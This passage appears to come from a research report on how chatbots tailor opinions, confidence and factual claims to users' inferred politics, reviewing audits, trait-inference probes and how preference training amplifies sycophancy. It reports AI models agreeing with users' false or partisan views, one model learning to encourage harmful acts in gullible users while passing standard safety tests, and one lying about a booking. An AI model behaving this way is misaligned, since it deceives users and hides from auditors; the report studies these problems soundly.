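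*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, compared forms of personalisation more directly, though the topic was relationships rather than politics. Over five days, 992 people talked with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model had access to earlier conversations with some of them, a survey-based profile of others, and no prior information about the rest. Repeated contact affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did, but personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Memory could therefore matter more by changing what people ask and tell a model than by improving its arguments, but the study did not test whether this makes them easier to persuade.

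### Does a small gain mean a small risk?

These experiments are reasonably good evidence that tailoring adds little to persuasion, at least for facts such as age and party and for models up to the spring of 2025. The British estimate is precise, and the two American experiments with GPT-4 agree with it. The experiments are weaker evidence that chatbots that tailor pose little risk, because newer models may use personal data better and none of these studies gave a model years of someone's private conversations.

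Personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, so a party without any voter data could still have about 95% of the persuasive effect, and privacy rules that denied it the data would barely reduce that effect. The small gain from personal data therefore doesn't show that the risk is small. Velez and colleagues make a better argument for a small risk, which is that few people will sit through a persuasive conversation they didn't ask for. This argument applies less to voters who bring up politics themselves.

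As in the experiments on campaign ads, personal data could affect only how the AI argued, not which side it took. The 0.43 points therefore don't measure the effect of a chatbot taking different positions with different people.

In some of the experiments, the same AI system argued opposite positions to different people. In the two American experiments, GPT-4 argued for stricter immigration policy with people who favoured a looser one, and for looser policy with people who favoured a stricter one. The covert assistant likewise praised basic income to its critics and criticised it to its supporters. Both systems needed to know only each person's opinion on the issue, not a detailed profile.

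A party's chatbot could instead argue for the motorway with commuters and against it with conservationists. If each conversation had the average British effect, the two groups would move 17 points further apart, even if the chatbot used the same arguments for everyone in a group. In practice they would probably move apart by less, because people who already agree have less room to move. For the same reason, a persuasion experiment may record little effect from a chatbot that only tells people what they already think.

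Such a chatbot can still affect an election. In a study by Lin and colleagues, Americans who talked to a chatbot that supported their own candidate were about 2 points more likely to say they would vote than those who talked to one that supported the opponent.

The accuracy figures also don't show whether people heard the same facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked each claim against outside evidence, not against what the model had told other people. A chatbot could falsely tell a commuter that a motorway will halve traffic in the region, and falsely tell a conservationist that the motorway will double it. The two conversations could be equally persuasive and have the same accuracy score, so neither figure would reveal the contradiction.

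## Audits of whether chatbots change their claims with the user

To test whether a chatbot contradicts itself from one user to the next, researchers ask it the same question many times and vary only who appears to be asking. This method, called a paired-persona test, comes from experiments on discrimination in which researchers sent employers near-identical job applications under different names and counted the replies.

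### How a paired-persona test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot tells commuters and conservationists different things about the motorway. She writes two short introductions that are identical except that one user mentions a long commute and the other a love of wading birds. After each one, she asks whether the road will reduce traffic in the region. She repeats this perhaps 50 times for each persona, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

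A researcher has to ask the same question many times as each persona because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. If a chatbot says yes 60% of the time to everyone, two users will get different answers 48% of the time. With 50 answers for each persona, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more about one time in 20. Many researchers also ask the question without describing the user, to see which persona changed the answer.

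The researcher can reveal the persona to the chatbot in several ways. A label such as "I am a conservative" is easy to control, but few people introduce themselves like that. A user who gives opinions gradually is more realistic, but the chatbot replies to those opinions, so the conversations being compared differ in more than the persona by the time the researcher asks her question.

She also has to decide what counts as a different answer. The table shows six things that could change.

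| What changes | Answer to the commuter | Answer to the conservationist |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Is pleased about the shorter drive, then gives the facts | Sympathises about the marsh, then gives the same facts |
| Emphasis | Mostly covers journey times | Mostly covers the marsh |
| Sources | Recommends a motoring club's report | Recommends a bird charity's report |
| Opinion | The road is a good idea | The road is a bad idea |
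| Confidence | Traffic will fall, with 95% certainty | Traffic will fall, with 70% certainty |
| Fact | Traffic will fall | Traffic will rise |

Opinions and facts are substantive claims, so a chatbot that changes either to suit the user is doing what the motorway candidate did when she made opposite promises. Changes in confidence are harder to classify. The chatbot tells both users that traffic will probably fall, but it gives them different percentages for how likely that is, and the same evidence can't justify both.

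### Tone and emphasis

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested what ChatGPT does with information it keeps between conversations. They gave GPT-4o four opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, typical of either Republican or Democratic voters. They either entered the opinions as custom instructions or got ChatGPT to store them in its memory. Then they opened new chats and asked eight questions, mostly about other subjects.

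When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT with the Republican custom instructions suggested finishing physical barriers on the border and supporting local school choice. With the Democratic instructions, it suggested investing in clean energy and introducing automatic voter registration. It often raised the same topic with both personas but gave different reasoning. When it used its memory, ChatGPT recommended better education to both, but it stressed national history and shared values to the Republican, and social mobility and underserved areas to the Democrat. Its answers on the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone, and its choice of news stories showed no relation to the persona.

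The study is small, and ChatGPT answered most questions only once for each version of a persona. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also calculated what share of the distinct words in two answers appeared in both. On average, answers to the two versions of the Republican persona shared 23% of their words, and answers to the Republican and Democratic personas with memory shared 24%. By this measure, two answers to the same Republican differed about as much as answers to a Republican and a Democrat. The border barrier fits the persona so well that it doesn't look accidental, but one answer isn't enough to tell how often ChatGPT would suggest it.

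ChatGPT's memory also recorded the personas unevenly. It stored the Democratic persona's support for diversity programmes after one message, but it still had not stored the Republican persona's opposition after 20 messages, and kept offering counterarguments until the researchers explicitly told it to remember. A chatbot's stored record of a user may therefore differ from what the user has told it.

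A change in emphasis can matter a lot if the chatbot leaves out something the user needs. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) had twelve invented smokers ask six models for help quitting. The smokers were aged 16, 21, 40 or 68 and described themselves as novices, fairly well informed, or experts. Every model named prescription medicines less often to the 16-year-olds. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of those to people aged 40 or 68.

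Some of that gap has a medical reason, since American regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents. A difference between users is therefore not always a fault, and an auditor has to know the right answer for each user. The results for expertise are harder to defend. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer core facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included an average of 4.2 of the seven facts for novices and 2.7 for experts. The models may have omitted basic facts because experts would be expected to know them already. But the expert personas also differed from the novice personas in their jobs and smoking histories, and Yousefi and colleagues caution that expertise may not be the cause.

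### Sources and recommendations

For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 play users who talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and to Grok in January and February 2026. The conversations covered immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users had five political outlooks, from progressive activist to right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version. They argued for their views but never named their ideology. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations of outlook and tone 100 times.

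ChatGPT and Grok both recommended news sources that matched the user's apparent politics. About 95% of Grok's recommendations for right-wing outlets went to the two conservative personas, and about 81% of its recommendations for left-wing outlets went to the two liberal ones, based on political ratings from the company AllSides. ChatGPT also recommended liberal and centrist outlets to a wide range of users, while Grok did the same with conservative outlets, especially Fox News.

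Book recommendations followed the same pattern. Grok suggested the left-wing writer Noam Chomsky almost exclusively to the progressive persona. Both chatbots recommended George Orwell, a socialist, mostly to the populist-right persona, which received 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of his books and 62% of Grok's. ChatGPT also suggested health-food and vegan restaurants to progressives more than to anyone else, although such places made up a tiny share of its restaurant suggestions. Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) similarly found that chatbots made racially stereotyped recommendations, both to users who stated their race and to users who only hinted at it.

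If a conservative and a liberal each follow a different reading list from a chatbot, they may learn different facts about an election, even though the chatbot stated none itself. The two lists can't contradict each other, because a reading list makes no claim. A conservative who has just complained about the mainstream media may even be glad of a source he trusts.

### Opinions

*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. An AI played the user, with instructions to win the chatbot over, and also judged the outcome. It ended the conversation with one codeword if it thought it had succeeded and another if it gave up. Agreement rates ranged from 50% to 98% when broken down by outlook and tone.

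Most of the changes in position came from the chatbots rather than the AI-played users. Bisbee and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o read the conversations and rate whether each user had kept its position. In most combinations of persona, tone and topic, more than 85% had. The highest rate of users fully abandoning their position was 11%, among curious centrists discussing elections.

These agreement rates don't show that the chatbots contradicted themselves, because many of the opposing personas' claims are compatible. For example, the populist argued that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the mainstream liberal argued that claims about illegal immigrants voting are exaggerated. On vaccines, the populist defended the right to question official medical claims, while the liberal wanted medical professionals to judge vaccine safety. A chatbot could consistently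 agree with all four statements. Other pairs are much closer to a contradiction, such as the claims that American elections are vulnerable to manipulation and that they are overwhelmingly secure.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, avoided this problem by giving every persona the same multiple-choice questions. They collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from two political quizzes and Pew Research Center surveys, so the researchers could check whether a model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. On the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, they varied one introductory sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

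For 30 of these questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The table shows both results.

| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) | Models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and moved all six models to the Republican side. The progressive introduction raised it by only 10 to 17 points. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by how far the answers moved from the baseline.

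This asymmetry arises partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on 77% of questions can move only 23 points further toward them. Törnberg and Schimmel think there is another reason. When askers didn't introduce themselves, the models usually guessed that they were researchers, pollsters or academics who wanted the Democratic answer, so telling the models that the asker was a progressive Democrat changed little. If this explanation is right, earlier studies that placed chatbots on the left were partly measuring how the models adapted to whoever seemed to be testing them.

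A model might also take the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this partly because the models that started furthest left shifted right the most, whereas they would expect a committed left-wing model to resist such an instruction. This argument is not strong, because if the introduction brings every model to about the same conservative position, for whatever reason, the models that start further left will shift more. Törnberg and Schimmel have better evidence in the models' answers to a question about what the asker wanted, though they acknowledge that a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer. They also accept that following instructions probably played some part.

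The survey items ask for views, so these results show models changing their stated positions, not their factual claims. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not set out both sides or decline to answer.

Many models change their claims with the user when they have room to. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with six newer systems. In each conversation, a scripted user gradually revealed an opinion, asked a question, and twice pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, every system except GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in at least three quarters of its answers. The table shows how often each system took a position on abortion and how much its average position varied between groups of users, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

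| System | Answers that took a position | Lowest and highest group average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | None |

GPT-5.5 told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, and offered strong conservatives something like a compromise. DeepSeek usually declined to answer, but when it did answer, it took almost opposite positions with different users. Claude varied mainly in whether it took a position, which it did in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

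All six systems readily agreed with users' opinions on a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion is specific to the topic.

An average over all users would miss most of this tailoring. A chatbot whose answers score 2 for half its users and 8 for the other half has the same average as one whose answers score 5 for everyone. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that their averages on abortion were 5.1 and 4.7 when refusals were counted as neutral. But when they took a position, the older version sided with both liberals and conservatives, while the newer one sided only with conservatives.

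GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored all the answers in this audit, a possible weakness because both were also among the systems tested. The main results hold with either model's scores alone, and a human coder's scores for a sample of answers were within one point of the models' scores in 78% of cases.

A chatbot's answer can change with a user's wording even when the user states no opinion. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones.

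The two closed models from autumn 2026 differed in how much the wording of a question affected them. In multiple-choice questions, the wording reversed GPT-6 Luna's position in 20.9% of pairs, but Claude Haiku 5.5's in at most 0.9%. When users stated their ideology, both models shifted their answers towards it. Their answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.68 points on a five-point scale for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A user's race, gender, age and education made much less difference.

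Loaded terms reversed 24% of the open-weight models' multiple-choice answers but only 9.8% of their free-text answers. Multiple-choice audits may therefore exaggerate how often a model would switch sides because of an ordinary user's wording. Fortune (2025) reports that an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections also concluded that "models can be sensitive to steering".

A *Financial Times* test found that chatbots moved committed partisans on both sides away from extreme views on average, even when the chatbots knew the users' politics, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. This is compatible with the audits' findings, because a chatbot can lean towards each user and still be more moderate than either of them. GPT-5.5's compromise on abortion, for example, was closer to the strong conservatives' view than its usual answer was, but still well short of a ban. Two users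 can therefore both become more moderate after talking to the same chatbot, even though it gave them different opinions.

### Confidence and facts

After each set of conversations, Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbots how confident "we" can be, from 0 to 100, that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 American elections were secure, and that vaccines don't cause autism. Both chatbots adjusted their scores to the user's apparent politics, although the right number doesn't depend on who is asking. ChatGPT's confidence that the elections were secure differed even between mainstream and extreme conservatives, although GPT-4o had trouble telling these two personas apart when the researchers showed it the personas' opening statements.

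Grok's average scores remained high for every group, at roughly 80 or above for the election and above 90 for the other two questions. The groups differed more in how often Grok gave a score of exactly 100. Bisbee and colleagues point out that a score of 90% may reassure one person and make another suspicious. A conservative who already doubts the election result could easily take a slightly lower score as support for those doubts.

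They also asked three questions in plain words, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear no in about 60–70% of its answers to extreme conservatives and more than 85% of those to centrists and liberals. Grok did so in about 75% of its answers to liberals and 65% of those to extreme conservatives.

The remaining answers were usually softer versions of the same claim. ChatGPT might acknowledge "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence, or it might say only that there was no credible evidence of *widespread* fraud. A conservative who reads the whole answer learns roughly what a liberal learns, but may be less sure of it. The narrower wording also leaves open the possibility of smaller-scale fraud, which a plain "no" would have ruled out.

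On the other two questions, the answers barely changed. ChatGPT denied that vaccines do more harm than good in practically all its answers to every persona, and Grok did so in over 90% of its answers to most personas. When asked about the main cause of global warming, both chatbots mentioned natural causes in few of their answers. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adapt where they can hedge without saying something plainly false. They can use phrases like "concerns have been raised" when answering the election question, but they have much less room to hedge on whether vaccines do more harm than good.

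In Timoneda's audit, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave climate sceptics nearly the same answers as people who accept the science, even under pressure. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, their averages for the two groups differed by less than 0.2 points. Gemma also kept to the consensus when it took a position, but it declined to take one in almost half its answers to sceptics.

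Grok was the exception, averaging 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing but only 6.8 with strong sceptics. In most of its answers to sceptics, it accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is. In about a quarter, it sided with the sceptics and called the warming mostly natural. This is the clearest case in these audits of a chatbot changing its claims about a politically contested fact to suit the user.

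Grok had shown little sign of this in the earlier audit, which used a different version and different conversations. Bisbee and colleagues' users had discussed immigration, elections and vaccines before the climate question, so Grok had only their general politics as evidence of their views on climate. Timoneda's users had just spent several messages doubting climate science. A chatbot may keep its claims the same for conservatives in general but change them for a person who disputes the fact itself. An audit that reveals only a user's party to the chatbot could miss this.

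Factual answers can also get worse for reasons unrelated to agreeing with the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models on questions with a single correct answer and found lower accuracy when the user appeared to be less educated. Such users may be less able to notice the mistakes.

### From invented users to real ones

Bisbee and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what happens in ordinary use. Their AI-played users expressed political views more clearly and consistently than most people do, which made it easier for the chatbots to infer those views. Real political conversations with chatbots are often a single question and reply, which may not reveal what the user believes. For example, someone who mentions voter fraud could be an election denier or a student writing an essay.

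This is a good reason to expect smaller effects in a typical conversation, but it may not hold for every user. A chatbot with months of stored memories could know more about someone's politics than ChatGPT could learn from three arguments with a stranger. The audits that used invented users with short histories provide little evidence about this case.

To see whether anything similar happens with real people, Bisbee and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations between volunteers and older versions of ChatGPT. They found only 39 volunteers who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative, so they measured political vocabulary instead, using 60 pairs of terms such as "death tax" and "estate tax". After removing conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective, they scored the user's side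 and ChatGPT's side of each conversation separately, from −1 for entirely liberal terms to +1 for entirely conservative ones.

Across 7,674 conversations, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32 points for each one-point rise in the user's score. Its replies to two users at opposite ends of the scale would therefore differ by about 0.64 points on average. The 0.32 figure hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations on the same topic, from the same country and with the same version of ChatGPT. It rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same person, so ChatGPT was apparently responding to what the user wrote in each conversation and not only to a fixed impression of the user.

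This shows that real users' wording affects ChatGPT's wording, which is a change in tone or emphasis. Someone who asks about the "death tax" and gets an answer that uses the term may have received the same facts as someone who asked about the "estate tax". Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that such terms can also change a model's position, but they tested this with questions they wrote themselves. To test it with real conversations, researchers would need to find pairs of users who asked the same thing in different words and compare the claims ChatGPT made to each.

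## How a model infers who is asking and why training rewards agreement

A chatbot can tell commuters and conservationists different things about a motorway even if nobody intended it to. For this to happen, it must pick up some sign of who is asking, and its training must have made it more likely to agree with that person. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

### Guessing traits from ordinary text

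An inferred identity is what a system concludes about a person's politics, age, religion or other traits from indirect signs. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, income and location. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time. One user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

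"Right" here means that the model agreed with the researchers, who had labelled the same profiles by hand. The study therefore shows that a model can match a careful human reader at about a hundredth of the cost. Software that strips personal details from text didn't prevent this, because slang and context still revealed those details.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a trait outside those eight, political affiliation. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, they had GPT-4o guess whether people were Democrats or Republicans from posts on subjects other than politics. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect guessing scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.69 for users of the debating site Debate.org and 0.80 for Reddit users. The Reddit users were popular members of partisan forums, so ordinary people are probably harder to classify.

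Posts about religion on Debate.org revealed people's politics almost as well as posts about politics did, while posts about sport and music revealed much less. GPT-4o also inferred Reddit users' politics better when it had more comments. It scored 0.61 using a user's comments in a single forum and 0.80 when it combined its most confident guesses across several forums. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations may therefore be able to infer much more than one that sees a single question.

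Sometimes a model is told who is asking. Claude Code, a programming tool from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the model the email address on the user's account. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude with 280 user identities on tasks where identity should not have mattered. When the user was identified as a well-known AI figure, Claude reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded other answers slightly more harshly. The effects were largest for a few individuals. Confidence fell by 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character.

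These effects are small and not political, but they would be hard to catch by reading the model's written reasoning. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the main experiment mentioned that the user was someone recognisable. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examines assistants that infer a user's beliefs from emails, messages and notes, and also finds cases where the model adopted those beliefs but its written reasoning didn't record this.

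### Reading and changing the model's picture of its user

As a language model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a user's traits from these numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this with an open version of Meta's Llama 2 in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They generated thousands of conversations with invented users of known age, gender, education and social class. On conversations held back from training, the probes identified these traits with 94% to 98% accuracy.

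A trait can be readable from the activations without affecting what the chatbot says, so Chen and colleagues tested for an effect by shifting the activations towards one kind of user or another and asking 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the right kind of user at least 93% of the time. In one case, the chatbot had mentioned both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it changed this factual claim and said that there were no direct flights, although the user had said nothing to prompt the change.

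In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues later found similar internal user models in several open chatbots. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) added political orientation to the traits studied. They used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are written to get a chatbot to break its rules. After each one, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, and trained a small component to compress whatever determined its answers into 128 numbers that they could edit and put back into the model. In Llama 3.1, an edit changed the model's inference about the targeted trait in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size.

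The edits were not very precise, because they also changed 37% of the model's conclusions about other traits. Holmov and colleagues mostly measured what the model concluded about the user, and their examples of changed answers cover topics like film recommendations. Changing the model's conclusion about a user's politics would plausibly change its political claims too, but these experiments don't establish that.

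Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on users who stated their traits outright, following the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). These probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on the mixture of real conversations and adversarial prompts. A model may therefore represent someone who announces "I am a conservative" differently from someone whose conservatism comes through over weeks. If a chatbot audit uses only invented users who announce their traits, it could overestimate or underestimate what happens to real users.

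### How training can magnify a small preference

Knowing who is asking doesn't by itself give a chatbot any reason to agree with them. A likely reason comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores without moving too far from how it originally behaved. If this training worked perfectly, the result would be

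new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. A small β lets the reward dominate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same formula, but its β is equal to 1/β in this report.

Suppose a commuter tells a chatbot that the motorway will surely reduce traffic in the region and asks whether that's right. Before training, the chatbot is equally likely to agree or disagree. Raters who compare the two answers prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first, which here is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/β), where β sets how strongly training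 penalises departures from the original model. If β is 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, the same as the raters' preference. If β is 0.1, they become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot agrees 98% of the time.

A conservationist then writes that the road will surely increase traffic. The same reward model now scores the opposite claim higher, because it agrees with this user. The chance that the chatbot tells the commuter that traffic will fall and the conservationist that it will rise is 25% before training and about 97% after. Both answers result from the same rule of rewarding agreement, without anyone writing a message for either group.

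Shapira and colleagues point out that collecting preferences from people on both sides of an issue would not solve this, because raters can favour answers that agree with the user, whichever side the user is on. The reward also applies to one conversation at a time, so the chatbot loses nothing by contradicting in one conversation what it said in another, just as the motorway candidate loses nothing by contradicting herself when she speaks to each group privately.

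The outcome also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before this training. The table keeps the 60% preference and a β of 0.1.

| Agreed before training | Agrees after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

If a model is almost certain of a fact, it rarely produces a false answer, so training has few false answers to reinforce. This may be one reason chatbots in the audits gave nearly everyone the same answer on whether vaccines do more harm than good, but adapted their answers more on questions where they could hedge.

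### What the example leaves out

The two answers in the example differ only in whether they agree with the user. Real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, and raters care about those too. If accuracy outweighed agreement and raters preferred the true answer 60% of the time, the same arithmetic would make the chatbot 58 times as likely to give the true answer as the other one.

The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which actual training only approximates. Developers estimate rewards from a limited number of comparisons. Many developers also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. The 58-to-1 ratio therefore shows how a modest preference could have a large effect, but it isn't a forecast for any actual chatbot.

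Training can also reduce agreement when raters prefer it more often than not. Suppose that in nine of ten comparisons, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is dangerous, and they reject it 99% of the time. Overall, they still choose agreement 54% of the time. But the average reward gap is slightly below zero, because the one near-unanimous rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, so light training would make the chatbot agree a little less.

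### How much raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers.

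No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. If agreement raised that chance from 50% to 56%, the odds in the motorway example would be about 11 to 1 instead of 58 to 1.

Sharma and colleagues' estimate doesn't separate agreeing with someone who is right, which is no fault, from agreeing with someone who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in three collections of human preferences in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, close to the figure in the example. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, that share was only about 52%.

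Much of the preference was for answers that agreed with valid claims. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But they add that a model rewarded for agreeing with people who are right may still learn to agree in general.

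Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When a chatbot wrote several answers to one of these questions and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of answers grew. On the other questions, it became less common. Optimising for the same reward can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

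Rewards for agreement can also come from AI judges, which developers use to score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model on criteria that stressed each value and, for comparison, on criteria that played it down. Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the result shows that badly chosen criteria can increase such agreement, but not that they usually do.

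Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 fully trained models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A previous conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased agreement, even when that person was not the user, whereas a long analytical text slightly reduced it. The models apparently agreed more partly because the context was personal, and not only because it indicated what the user believed.

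### Training on users' own feedback

Paid raters usually judge conversations that somebody else might have had, and the model has no information about the raters, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. A company can also train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which could let the model learn to treat different users differently.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3 and simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers had 2% of the users give a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to act on the urge, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Each conversation included a short description of the user, which for the 2% included hints that the person was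 gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour of the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions of the 2% didn't say they were gullible, so it needed only some sign that set them apart. Nobody had told it to treat the two groups differently, but it got the most approval by doing so.

In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and every user rewarded agreement. The model already agreed with users often before it was trained on these rewards, and by the end of training it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

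The users were simulated and the models fairly small, so the experiment doesn't show how often real feedback has this effect. But standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of its users. An audit can miss such behaviour completely unless one of its invented users resembles the people the model targets.

Some evidence also comes from real products. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributed a decline in a model's behaviour to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

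### Training that reduces agreement

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the motorway example, a penalty of 0.41 exactly cancels the raters' preference and brings the odds of agreement back to even, where they started. The penalty only stops training from making the chatbot worse. Shapira and colleagues derive it mathematically and don't train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

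The penalty requires software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees by leaving things out. It also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. A question such as whether the road is a good idea may have no accepted answer, so the penalty wouldn't stop a chatbot from telling each side that it is right.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler change. Before the reward model scored an answer, they added a passage in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Answers chosen with these scores were more truthful than those chosen with the ordinary scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that training doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting.

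Some remedies can make the problem harder to see. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the feedback training. Even when safety training made up as much as three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool failed, the model stopped lying about having booked a ticket and began talking users out of the trip.

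Users could also detect some tailoring themselves. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows the chatbot's current estimate of a user's age, gender, education and social class, and lets the user change the estimate and get a new answer. Their 19 participants, mostly students and researchers, used it to expose biased answers. If the dashboard also covered politics, a commuter could see what the chatbot would have told a conservationist.

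### Who sets the target

Preference training resembles the way campaigns test ads and keep the best one, because it makes a chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that people approve of. In both cases, a message can succeed without anyone understanding why. But a campaign tests ads to win votes, and it gains little by telling a firm opponent that he is right. A chatbot trained on approval is rewarded for agreeing with him, so it would tend to strengthen the views people already have, whereas a campaign also wants to change some of them.

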